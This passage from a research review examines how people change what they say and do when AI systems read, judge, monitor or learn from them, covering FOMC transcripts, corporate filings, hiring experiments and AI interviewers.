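For a second measure, Hansen and colleagues trained a statistical model on hand-coded dissents to estimate, from the topics a member raised, how likely that member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan. By this measure, the probability of not dissenting rose by about three percentage points more for newcomers than for veterans with 20 more years' experience. There was no such gap at the false date. But the measure shows no significant change across the committee as a whole. There is therefore better evidence that FOMC meetings became less conversational than that members voiced less disagreement, and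 any loss of disagreement was probably concentrated among newer members.

The change is larger in the official votes. According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993, a fall from more than five a year to one every five years. The regional presidents kept dissenting, with 72 dissents in the same two decades. Calomiris believes that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

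The transcripts don't easily explain the committee's united front, because dissenting votes were already public: the Fed published votes by name before 1993. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the united front to the committee's internal dynamics, above all the unusual power of the chair. Greenspan also used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But these visits can't explain the changes in how newcomers spoke, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out the governors and studied only the presidents and the chair.

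### Whose topics the others took up

Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence to find out whether the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. They reasoned that members take up one another's informative remarks. A member scores highly if others later talk about the same topics, and higher still if those others are influential themselves. Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links they receive works similarly.

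Newcomers' influence rose relative to veterans'. Within a meeting, their influence on the whole committee rose by 2 to 7 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan rose by 2 to 12 percent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

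That conclusion is less secure than the findings about numbers and questions. The FOMC often discusses the same topics at consecutive meetings, so a newcomer who sticks closely to the common agenda in November will sound like everyone else in December without having persuaded anybody. Conformity could therefore raise the influence score from one meeting to the next, where the results are strongest.

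### From the FOMC to a meeting with a notetaker

The FOMC had no AI in the room, but its members reacted to learning that their passing talk would become a permanent text with their names on it. An AI notetaker can make the same change in an ordinary meeting, so the study is relevant to the effect of keeping a record. It doesn't show what a summary or a score adds, because the members expected only human readers.

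Some differences suggest a stronger effect in an office. FOMC members knew that nobody outside would read their words until five years later, while a manager may have a notetaker's transcript within minutes. Few employees have as much job security as a governor, whose full term is 14 years.

The benefits may also be harder to reproduce. FOMC members had weeks to prepare and received detailed staff briefings, and most of the improvement came in the part of the meeting they had prepared for. Discussion declined in the part where they had to respond to the chair. A team that meets at short notice to react to its manager's proposal is in a similar position to the FOMC in that second part, so its members may conform more without preparing better.

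The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on one day and read prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, wrote the 2014 review behind that policy. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, co-author of the study of dissent, expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

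### Software that reads company reports

Listed US companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Investment firms increasingly use software to read them. Luke Ellis, the chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, got coaching to avoid words and phrases that such software might mark down.

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies in general do something similar. They measured AI readership mainly from the SEC's download logs. They counted a visitor as a machine if its internet address downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, or if the logs identified it as a web crawler. By that definition, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003, or 39 percent of all downloads, to about 165 million in 2016, or 78 percent.

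An AI hasn't necessarily analysed every downloaded file, and Cao and colleagues call the count an upper bound. They traced many of the heaviest downloads to quantitative hedge funds such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. But the 20 most active investment firms they identified account for only about 2.5 million downloads in thirteen years, a tiny share of the total. Some investors may download through data vendors or rented servers, and some of the machines may have nothing to do with investing. Two findings support the measure. Trading in a company's shares started sooner after a filing when the company had more machine downloads, and companies with more of their shares held by AI-using hedge funds also had more machine downloads.

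Companies with more machine downloads also produced reports that software could handle more easily, which is a harmless adaptation. In NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a table scores badly on readability if its formatting prevents a program from recognising it. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads, or roughly six times as many, went with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in readability. Downloads by people showed no such relationship.

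### The list of bad words

For years, researchers measured how negative a text was by counting words from a general psychological dictionary compiled at Harvard. The dictionary works badly for company reports because it treats words such as "liability" as negative, though accountants use them neutrally. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and many investors began using it in their programs. Companies could then look up which words those programs counted as negative.

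Cao and colleagues used the list's publication for a difference-in-differences analysis of about 158,000 filings:

1. They estimated how many machine downloads each company could expect for a filing from the average for its filings over the previous four quarters.
2. They counted the negative words on the 2011 list, per 100 words of text, in filings from 2004 to 2010 and from 2012 to 2016. They left out 2011 itself.
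3. They compared the change in companies that expected many machine downloads with the change in those that expected few. The regression allows each company and each year its own average.
4. They repeated the comparison with the Harvard list, which had been available since the 1990s and so should show no change in 2011.

The average filing had 1.63 words from the 2011 list in every 100. After publication, companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads reduced this by an additional 0.09. Their use of words from the Harvard list went up by 0.05. The gap between the two is therefore:

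(−0.09) − (+0.05) = −0.14

In a report of 30,000 words, the fall of 0.09 per 100 means about 26 fewer negative words out of nearly 490, a reduction of about 5 percent that a human reader would be unlikely to notice. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers replaced words on the new list with synonyms from the old one. The words that disappeared most often included "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "declined". Companies with many machine readers also used fewer legal terms, words that signal uncertainty, weak words such as "possibly" and strong words such as "must". Loughran and McDonald had shown that investors react badly to all of these.

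### Fashion, recovery or machines

The difference between companies probably isn't just a result of investor relations departments learning to sound more cheerful. Every group of companies used fewer negative words over time, but the year averages remove that shared trend. A general shift toward cheerfulness should also have reduced the use of words on the Harvard list, which didn't fall. And the companies with the most and the fewest machine downloads followed similar trends until 2010 and diverged only after the newer list appeared.

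A fashion that spread faster among some companies is harder to rule out. Machine downloads are higher for large companies with heavily traded shares, which can also afford the best communications advice. The main regression controls for size and trading, but it assumes their effects were the same before and after 2011. If advisers taught large clients to avoid the listed words because of how human analysts viewed those words, the regression could wrongly attribute the change to machine readers. The regression also controls for human downloads, but it doesn't test whether companies with many of them made the same change after 2011, which would be a useful check.

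The companies themselves may also have changed. As the financial crisis receded, fewer of them had to restructure or correct their accounts, so they had less reason to use the word "restatement". Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and the forced departure of chief executives, and the result held. Recovery from the crisis would also have had to reach the heavily downloaded companies first, and in the right year, to produce the pattern.

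The word list also circulated as a working paper from 2009, so 2011 is not an exact starting date. Any early readers who changed their language before then would probably have made the measured effect smaller.

The differences between companies also fit the idea that they managed their wording deliberately. The 2011 effect was about 40 percent smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where glossing over bad news can be expensive. It was about a third larger for companies that were about to raise a lot of money, although this difference could more easily be due to chance. Overall, a reaction to software is the best explanation for the change in wording, but it is less certain how much of the change was a reaction to software alone.

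Avoiding the words also seems to have made the software less useful. Cao and colleagues found that the list's ability to predict share returns weakened after 2011, although this often happens after researchers publish a way to predict returns.

### Voices on earnings calls

Managers also speak to investors, usually on conference calls about their results. Cao and colleagues ran recordings of 43,462 calls from 2010 to 2016 through software that rates how positive and how excited a voice sounds. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, managers' voices were 0.28 standard deviations more positive but only about 0.06 more excited. Good news doesn't seem to explain the positive voices, because the result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts.

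The evidence from the calls is the closest either natural experiment comes to showing people changing how they talk for a machine, but it is weaker than the evidence from the word list. There is no event that would allow a comparison of calls before and after it. Downloads of written reports are a proxy for software that listens to audio, and nobody established that the managers knew about such software. Companies that attract more investors of every kind might also hire better voice coaches, which could explain the result.

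### Writing for language models

A company can avoid the words on a published list without changing its message, but this is less likely to improve its score from a language model, which takes context into account. Google released BERT, one of the first widely used language models, in 2018, and Cao and colleagues treated its release as a second event. They scored sentences in the section of the annual report where managers discuss the year's results. Their download logs ended in June 2017, so they estimated AI readership from the companies' shareholders instead. They used the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the supply of IT graduates in the states where its investors were based.

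After 2018, companies with more AI-equipped shareholders cut their share of negative sentences more than other companies did, and the result was statistically significant on both measures. But 2019 was the only later year compared with 2016 and 2017. The scoring tool was a 2020 version of BERT trained on financial text, so companies couldn't have tested their 2019 reports on it. They could have used the original BERT, which Google made freely available, or they could have been writing more positively for some other reason.

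Later evidence is thinner. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (Lynn, 2025) summarises a study in which Keren Bar-Hava, a business professor at the Hebrew University, examined 108 management reports from 27 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. Their tone became steadily more positive, even when results got worse. The reports used words such as "growth" and "resilient" more often, and "might" and "could" less often. The most positive reports often came from the worst performers. Bar-Hava believes that companies are deliberately managing how algorithms judge them.

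Her findings fit that explanation, but the study has no comparison group of companies with few AI readers, and struggling companies had reasons to sound optimistic long before software read their reports. The period also includes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If companies began drafting reports with chatbots, the cheerful tone may come from the chatbots rather than from a wish to please AI readers. Lynn, a lawyer, is uneasy about AI writing disclosures for other AI to analyse.

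A study would need data on which companies drafted with AI and which had many AI readers to separate these causes. If the tone rose mainly among companies that used chatbots to write, whoever their readers were, the rise would be spillover from the tool. If it rose mainly among companies with many AI readers, including those whose staff still wrote every word, Bar-Hava's explanation would look much stronger.

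## Experiments on people who know an AI will judge, watch or learn from them

Nobody randomly assigned AI listeners to the central bankers or the listed companies, so the evidence from both depends on finding a fair comparison group. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to expect a machine or a person. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on individuals who expect an AI to judge them, monitor their work, or learn from their choices.

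### Describing oneself to an algorithm

Many employers use software to screen applicants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) tests whether people guess what such software values and describe themselves to match. It reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of them from Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take part in research.

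In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half learned that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and half that a person would. On 7-point scales, people who expected the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The researchers call this the AI assessment effect. In four variations on the study, the differences were 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. In a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the effect was stronger among younger people, but it didn't clearly depend on how much people knew about AI or how often they used it.

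Another study included people who simply described how they approach tasks, with no mention of an assessor. Their average analytical score was 5.42, against 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. The total shift can be split in the same way as the lost objections in the notetaker example:

(AI − no assessor) = (person − no assessor) + (AI − person)

0.43 = 0.18 + 0.25

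People presented themselves as more analytical when they expected to be assessed, whether by a person or an AI, but more than half of the shift came from the assessor being an AI. Those who expected an AI assessor also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social considerations than those who expected a human one.

These shifts could change who gets a job. Participants returned at least four days later, and some then faced the other kind of assessor. If an employer selected only people who scored above 6, 27 percent would be chosen with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Not all of that difference is due to the AI, because people's answers vary from one week to the next even when nothing else changes.

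### Changing what people believe the AI values

Goergen and colleagues thought the cause was people's belief that AI values analysis over intuition. In the college study, participants rated the AI's emphasis on analytical qualities at 5.79 and a human assessor's at 4.19, and those who held the belief more strongly described themselves as more analytical. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried to change the belief.

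Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The task had a real reward, entry to an exclusive research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10, if all four come first, and 26, if all four come last. A total of 18 is balanced, and a lower total is more analytical. The table shows the median totals from four experiments, each with about 1,800 to 2,400 people.

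| Instructions to a third group | Person assesses | Algorithm assesses | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third group | 18 | 16 | – |
| Give reasons why your expectations of the algorithm might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Give a reason why the algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| An algorithm assesses first, and a person makes the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

A difference of two points is small, since moving one analytical attribute above two intuitive ones is enough to produce it. But the difference disappeared when people questioned their assumptions and reversed when they considered that the algorithm might care about intuition.

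This is good evidence that beliefs about the AI drive the effect, though the belief the researchers measured may not fully explain it. In a pretest, asking people to question their assumptions lowered that belief only partway, from 5.55 to 5.19, compared with 4.90 for a human assessor. Yet their rankings moved all the way to the human level. Some participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about which answers would get them into the pool. They would still have been tailoring their answers to the listener, but following the experimenters' cue instead of their own idea of AI.

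The setup in the last row of the table is the closest to an AI notetaker whose summary goes to a manager. Having a human make the decision roughly halved the effect.

### Applicants who didn't know about the study

Goergen and colleagues also advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a freelancing platform, saying once that an AI would assess applications and once that a person would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 usable applications, the average rating was 4.41 when the advertisement named an AI and 4.02 when it named a person, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (P = 0.042).

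These freelancers hadn't been told they were in a study, so the observer effect is less likely to have influenced the result. But the researchers invited 1,861 people, and fewer than one in five applied. An invitation that mentions AI may appeal more to analytical people, so the difference may partly reflect who applied. The researchers alternated between the two advertisements in batches of invitations, and they acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee random assignment.

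They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring test from the software company Equalture, which hadn't said who or what would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. An AI listener that nobody announces may have a similarly weak effect.

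### Captions for ChatGPT

An AI judge can also change how people do a task. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people in the US to write captions for 20 photographs. Participants earned an extra dollar whenever their caption ranked in the top 30 percent for that photograph. They knew from the start whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the captions. Because the same share of captions won a bonus in both groups, participants had no reason to adjust their effort to how lenient they expected the judge to be.

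People who wrote for ChatGPT produced longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). They pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, against 10.4 percent for the other group, which suggests that they more often used outside help such as ChatGPT. But roughly three-quarters of all the pasting came from 26 people who pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, so the difference depends heavily on which group each of them happened to be in.

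Almog and colleagues had ChatGPT and graduate students mark every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave higher marks to captions written for a human judge (6.32 against 6.05), while the graduate students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT (5.07 against 4.97). Among captions of equal length, both preferred the ones written for a human. The researchers conclude that, allowing for length, quality was lower when people expected an AI judge. But expecting an AI judge was one reason the captions were longer, and the graduate students liked longer captions, so this comparison doesn't show that the work as a whole got worse.

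Participants were also less happy about a high mark from ChatGPT than about one from a person (4.09 versus 4.41 on a 5-point scale). People may take less care over their words when they don't much mind what the reader thinks of them.

### An AI feed in a video call

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, put what looked like an AI into live video calls. A total of 157 students met in groups on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. In some calls, an account the researchers had created, named "AI Technology Feed", stayed throughout. In the others, the students met a research assistant who would be checking on them. After three minutes, every group received a message saying that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park.

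Students monitored by the AI came up with 6.07 attractions on average, compared with 8.37 for those monitored by a human. When asked for feedback on the study, 30.9 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6 percent of the human-monitored group. One student complained that "the AI monitor went off" when people were just trying to think.

The human assistant had also left the call and come back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI stayed and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 participants. This time both monitors appeared as a feed without video, stayed for the whole task and sent written messages. The gap narrowed, but participants still came up with fewer ideas under the AI (6.18 on average) than under the person (7.74). Seven participants criticised the AI and none criticised the human monitor.

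Participants in the AI group also felt they had less autonomy (3.91 against 4.61 on a 7-point scale). Schlund and Zitek had expected this to explain both the complaints and the lower output. People who felt less autonomy did complain more, but they didn't produce fewer ideas. The AI group's output may have been lower because the students were uneasy or distracted.

These experiments provide limited evidence about conversation because the researchers counted ideas that students wrote down alone after the Zoom discussion. There was also no unmonitored group, so the AI monitor may have suppressed ideas or the human monitor may have encouraged them. Both monitors reprimanded the students, which a notetaker wouldn't do, so a silent AI might have bothered them less.

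How people react to monitoring also depends on its purpose. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling by phone in a call centre where an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, participants expected less autonomy with the algorithm than with the person (2.49 against 2.85). When the purpose was to give them feedback to help them develop, the difference was not significant (3.18 against 3.03). Schlund and Zitek warn that a company that promises feedback and then uses the recordings in appraisals may provoke a worse reaction.

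### Monitoring and speaking up

Schlund and Zitek collected their data before the release of ChatGPT, and people may have grown more used to AI since then. In a more recent study of workplace monitoring, *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly varied whether workers in an online labour market were under digital surveillance and whether they received an explanation based on their earlier productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on output on average, but output fell when the researchers introduced or removed it without such an explanation. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Cornelius König found little sign in a 2025 review that electronic monitoring improves performance.

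There is less evidence on whether people speak up than on how much they produce. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice in the algorithmic era*, surveyed 260 Chinese food-delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Workers who felt more controlled by the platform's algorithms also said they made more suggestions for improving the work (a correlation of 0.46). Liang and colleagues argue that clear rules and feedback make the algorithm seem fair, and that workers who feel fairly treated are more willing to make suggestions.

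That result is the opposite of what a simple chilling effect would produce, but the study can't show that algorithmic control causes people to speak up. Each worker rated the control, the fairness and their own speaking up in a single survey, so a generally contented worker would score highly on all three. The fairness scale also includes whether workers have been able to express their views about the algorithm, which is close to measuring whether they speak up. Suggesting a better delivery procedure is also less risky than telling a manager that a project has failed.

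### Choices that train an AI

An AI listener may learn from what people say even if it doesn't score or monitor them. Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game to study how people behave when an AI will learn from them. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair.

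*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments, one with 217 participants and one with 339. Each participant accepted or refused 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. They refused offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

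Participants in the first experiment expected to meet the AI they were training, so they might just have wanted a more generous opponent. In the second experiment, some people trained an AI that only others would face. They refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, so self-interest wasn't the only motive. Refusing cost them very little, though. The bonus was 5 percent of the result of one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents. The result is also harder to interpret because the icon may have made people feel watched as well as learned from.

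*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, in which participants again changed their play to teach an AI to be fair. Participants could then return for another session in which, the researchers told them, their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained the AI kept up their new behaviour. Treiman and colleagues describe this as a habit, though people may also have decided which offers were acceptable and seen no reason to change their minds.

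Guarded speech may persist in the same way, which is a reason to distrust experiments in which the same team holds both recorded and unrecorded meetings.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. They refused unfair offers, even though accepting low offers was the profitable strategy because it would bring in money immediately and teach the AI to accept them later. This suggests that participants were acting more on intuition than on calculation.

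Other studies have found more calculated behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned their tastes. People told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it relied mainly on listening time. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but people also behaved differently depending on whether they expected to receive recommendations themselves, which Cen and colleagues take as evidence that this wasn't the main reason.

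### Keeping knowledge out of the data

Some people don't want to teach the AI at all. In 2020 the image-sharing site Unsplash released 25,000 pictures as a dataset for AI research. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) found that affected photographers changed the variety and novelty of what they contributed. Professionals, who have more to lose if a machine learns to do their work, reacted more strongly than amateurs.

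Employees who explain their work in recorded meetings may have the same worry. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, model it as a problem of bargaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced saleswoman brings in 100 a year and the company brings in nothing if her post is empty. With equal bargaining power, she and the company each get 50. Now suppose that the company trains an AI on recordings of her calls, and the AI can bring in 40 without her. She adds only 60, so her half is 30:

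½ × (100 − 40) = 30

If a worker had held back some of what she knew in the recorded calls, the AI would be worse and her pay would be higher. Workers in this model therefore have a reason to keep quiet even if no manager will ever punish them for a remark. They gain by concealing useful knowledge, whereas people in the deterrence model conceal criticism.

Cullen and colleagues tested how workers react to learning that AI can be trained on data from monitoring employees. In their survey experiment, 1,039 employed Americans watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only one group's video explained this use of monitoring data. That group reported being less willing to document their work and more likely to avoid monitoring. Among people with useful work information in personal messages or their own AI prompts, those who had seen the explanation were about 6 percent less willing to share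 it with their employer. These are stated intentions, and the effect is modest. Another question, closer to a real decision, asked whether the researchers could use participants' answers to train an AI to fill in surveys, a task many of them do for extra money. The group that had seen the explanation was less willing to allow it.

### One effect or several

The presence of an AI did not have one general effect on people in these experiments. Job applicants tried to give the AI what they thought it wanted. The students on Zoom produced less and complained. Players of the ultimatum game gave up money to teach the AI fairness, and employees said they would keep their expertise to themselves. A few words about the AI's purpose or methods reversed the applicants' behaviour, removed the difference in the call-centre scenario, and nearly doubled the use of the buttons on the music player.

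In all these reactions, people act on their beliefs about what the machine will do with their behaviour. This principle is weak, because it doesn't predict the direction of the change unless we know the belief. It does imply that "an AI will be present" is too vague a description for an experiment on meetings. The same notetaker could make people perform if they thought it would grade them, and hold back if they thought it would train their replacement. People sometimes tell a machine things they would hide from a person.

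Teaching the AI also doesn't fit neatly into the four routes of holding back, performing, deferring and taking up its words. An engineer might recite a full safety procedure in a recorded meeting because the transcript will train the company's assistant, even though everyone in the room already knows the procedure and she has nothing to gain. The transcript would look the same as if she were performing for the AI, but her motive would be different.

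### From applications and games to conversation

A job applicant writes only for the assessor, but a speaker in a meeting also has to make sense to colleagues, who would find it odd if the speaker suddenly sounded purely analytical to please the software. The effect on applicants is smaller when a person makes the hiring decision, which suggests that human listeners will weaken this kind of performance in a meeting, though the person assessing an applicant isn't in the room as colleagues are.

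The experiments also reminded people of the AI repeatedly. The caption writers saw the name of their judge under every photograph, and the ultimatum players saw the webcam icon in every round. People in a meeting may forget after ten minutes that it is being transcribed. The effect may therefore be strongest at the start of a meeting or when someone mentions the notetaker. A researcher could check this by comparing early and late remarks.

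Applicants also had time to consider their answers, while people in a discussion have to reply within seconds. That should make it harder to deliberately adjust what they say. But the ultimatum experiments suggest that some adjustments are intuitive, and these could still happen in fast conversation.

The effect could be larger or smaller outside experiments, where the stakes are often higher. Few people who would give up 15 cents to teach an AI fairness would give up a promotion to do so. But an employee whose recorded remarks feed into an appraisal has good reason to shape them carefully, while an applicant to a research pool loses little by being rejected.

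The finding about analytical qualities probably applies most directly to meetings. A hospital board member who thinks a proposed cut is unfair to elderly patients might expect an AI summary to leave out a moral objection and keep a number. She might then talk about the cost of readmissions instead. The minutes would still record her opposition, but the board would have discussed a different objection. None of these experiments measured this substitution.

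## Experiments on whether people tell an AI more than they tell a person

Clinics, survey companies and recruiters have started using AI interviewers, partly in the hope that people will answer awkward questions more frankly when nobody is there to judge them. The evidence for this is mixed, and much of the research measures how much people say or how comfortable they feel rather than whether they tell the truth.

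### A virtual interviewer with a person behind it

Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, led an early test in 2014. According to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, 239 adults attended a mock clinic appointment where an animated figure on a screen asked the questions. The researchers told half of them that the figure was automated and the other half that a person was controlling it.

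People who thought they were talking only to a computer opened up more and reported less fear of doing so, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* They were also more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones, according to USC's own account in USC Today.

An automated interviewer might also ask better or worse questions than a person does, which could change how much people disclose. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, separated this effect from the effect of believing that the interviewer is a computer. Participants talked to a figure that was either automated or operated by a person, and the researchers independently varied which of these they believed. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less reluctant to disclose and did less to make a good impression. Whether the figure was actually automated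 affected only their ratings of how usable the system was.

Researchers in this area infer honesty from people's reports of their own fear, questionnaires that detect implausibly flattering answers, how intensely people show emotion, and observers' ratings of how willing they seem to disclose. These are reasonable signs of openness, but researchers would need medical records or other independent evidence to find out whether the answers were true.

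### More topics and more text

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the largest trial of an AI interviewer, randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent first told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

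The AI's interviews covered an average of 6.78 of 14 possible topics, compared with 5.53 for the recruiters' interviews. Applicants assigned to the AI were also more likely to get an offer (9.73 percent against 8.70 percent). But the number of topics depends more on the interviewer than on the applicant's candour, because a topic counted as covered if the interviewer raised it and the applicant gave a relevant reply of at least three meaningful words. Recruiters also ended many more interviews early than the AI did because the applicant didn't meet some requirement.

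Employment records are an indirect check on honesty, since an applicant who falsely claims to be happy with night shifts will probably not last long. Among people who started work, 81.9 percent of the AI group and 82.0 percent of the recruiter group were still employed a month later, so there was no sign in these figures that applicants exaggerated more to the AI. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

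Applicants rated the two kinds of interview as equally comfortable, though only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey. In 5 percent of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes that the trial covered one recruitment firm, one labour market and one type of job.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller trial that compared both how much students said and how specific their answers were. The researchers analysed text-chat interviews with 41 university students, randomly assigned to an AI or a trained human interviewer, about times when they had needed help with their studies, including a time when they hadn't asked for it. The AI drew about 65 percent more text from each student because it asked more than twice as many questions. Individual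 answers tended to be longer with the human interviewers, though that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

Students skipped 22 questions, all in AI interviews. At the same rate, they would have skipped about ten with human interviewers. It seems easier to refuse a machine. A student who doesn't want to tell a person something may instead type a vague answer, which looks more cooperative but reveals no more than a skip.

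### Sensitive questions

Comparisons on sensitive subjects suggest that whether people tell an AI more than they tell a person depends on the topic. In *MimiTalk* (2025), a test of an AI interviewing system, AI-led interviews drew franker views on academic integrity, while human-led interviews drew richer accounts of negative experiences. People may find it easier to be blunt about cheating with a machine that won't disapprove, and easier to describe something painful to a person who might sympathise.

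People's stated preferences fit that account. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) asked participants whether they would rather disclose some topics to a chatbot than to a human. Fourteen found the chatbot easier, 6 preferred a human, and 44 saw little difference. Those who preferred a human mentioned the chatbot's lack of empathy and feared that their information would become part of its data. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), written by employees of the company that sells the system, reports that most respondents felt at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a human, though many of them felt the same about both.

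Feeling less pressure can also make people put in less effort. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants were more willing to share because no person was observing them. Others gave shallower answers, and one said they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper".

Some of the extra disclosure is also unwise. *Disclose with Care* (2026), in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, found that people overshared, and tested whether letting them edit the transcript afterwards would help. An employee who tells an AI more than she meant to may regret being so frank.

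### Less shame, more cheating

Experiments in which people can lie for money test honesty better. Researchers can measure lying across a group without catching any individual. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin in private and earn a dollar if they report heads. About 50 should toss heads. If 70 report heads, about 20 of the roughly 50 who tossed tails must have lied, or 40 percent.

*Honesty in the Digital Age* reports two experiments on cheating for money, with 866 people. Participants cheated significantly more when they dealt with a machine than with a person, even if the machine had human features. Those who dealt with a person were especially reluctant to report unlikely good luck, which suggests they cared how they looked. In the second experiment, dishonest people preferred to deal with the machine when they had a chance to cheat.

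This result seems to contradict Lucas's, but the same cause could explain both. Embarrassment stops a patient from admitting that he drinks heavily and a player from claiming an absurd winning streak, so removing it makes the patient more honest and the player less honest. Employees interviewed by an AI about a failed project might therefore admit more mistakes but also make more inflated claims about who tried to prevent the failure.

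People can also polish their answers without lying outright. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, studied 159 job candidates and other professionals in Serbia and Montenegro. The candidates had a reason to flatter themselves and the others did not. Self-flattery had less effect on personality scores that a chatbot inferred from conversation than on scores from a standard questionnaire, but the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. The chatbot's resistance to bias may partly mean that it measured personality poorly, because noisy scores barely rise when people flatter themselves. The study had no human interviewer, so it can't show whether people were more genuine with the chatbot than they would have been with a person.

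### When people tell a person more

In some studies, people prefer to confide in a person. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for a face-to-face doctor, 4.23 for a doctor on a chat screen, and 3.85 for a chatbot. Participants did not feel less inhibited with the chatbot.

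These are stated intentions about a conversation that never happened. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, found that different mechanisms drive what people intend to share with a chatbot and what they actually share. The participants who saw a doctor on a chat screen tended to agree that they had been chatting with a machine (5.12 on a 7-point scale, against 5.92 for the chatbot group), so the comparison between those two groups is weak.

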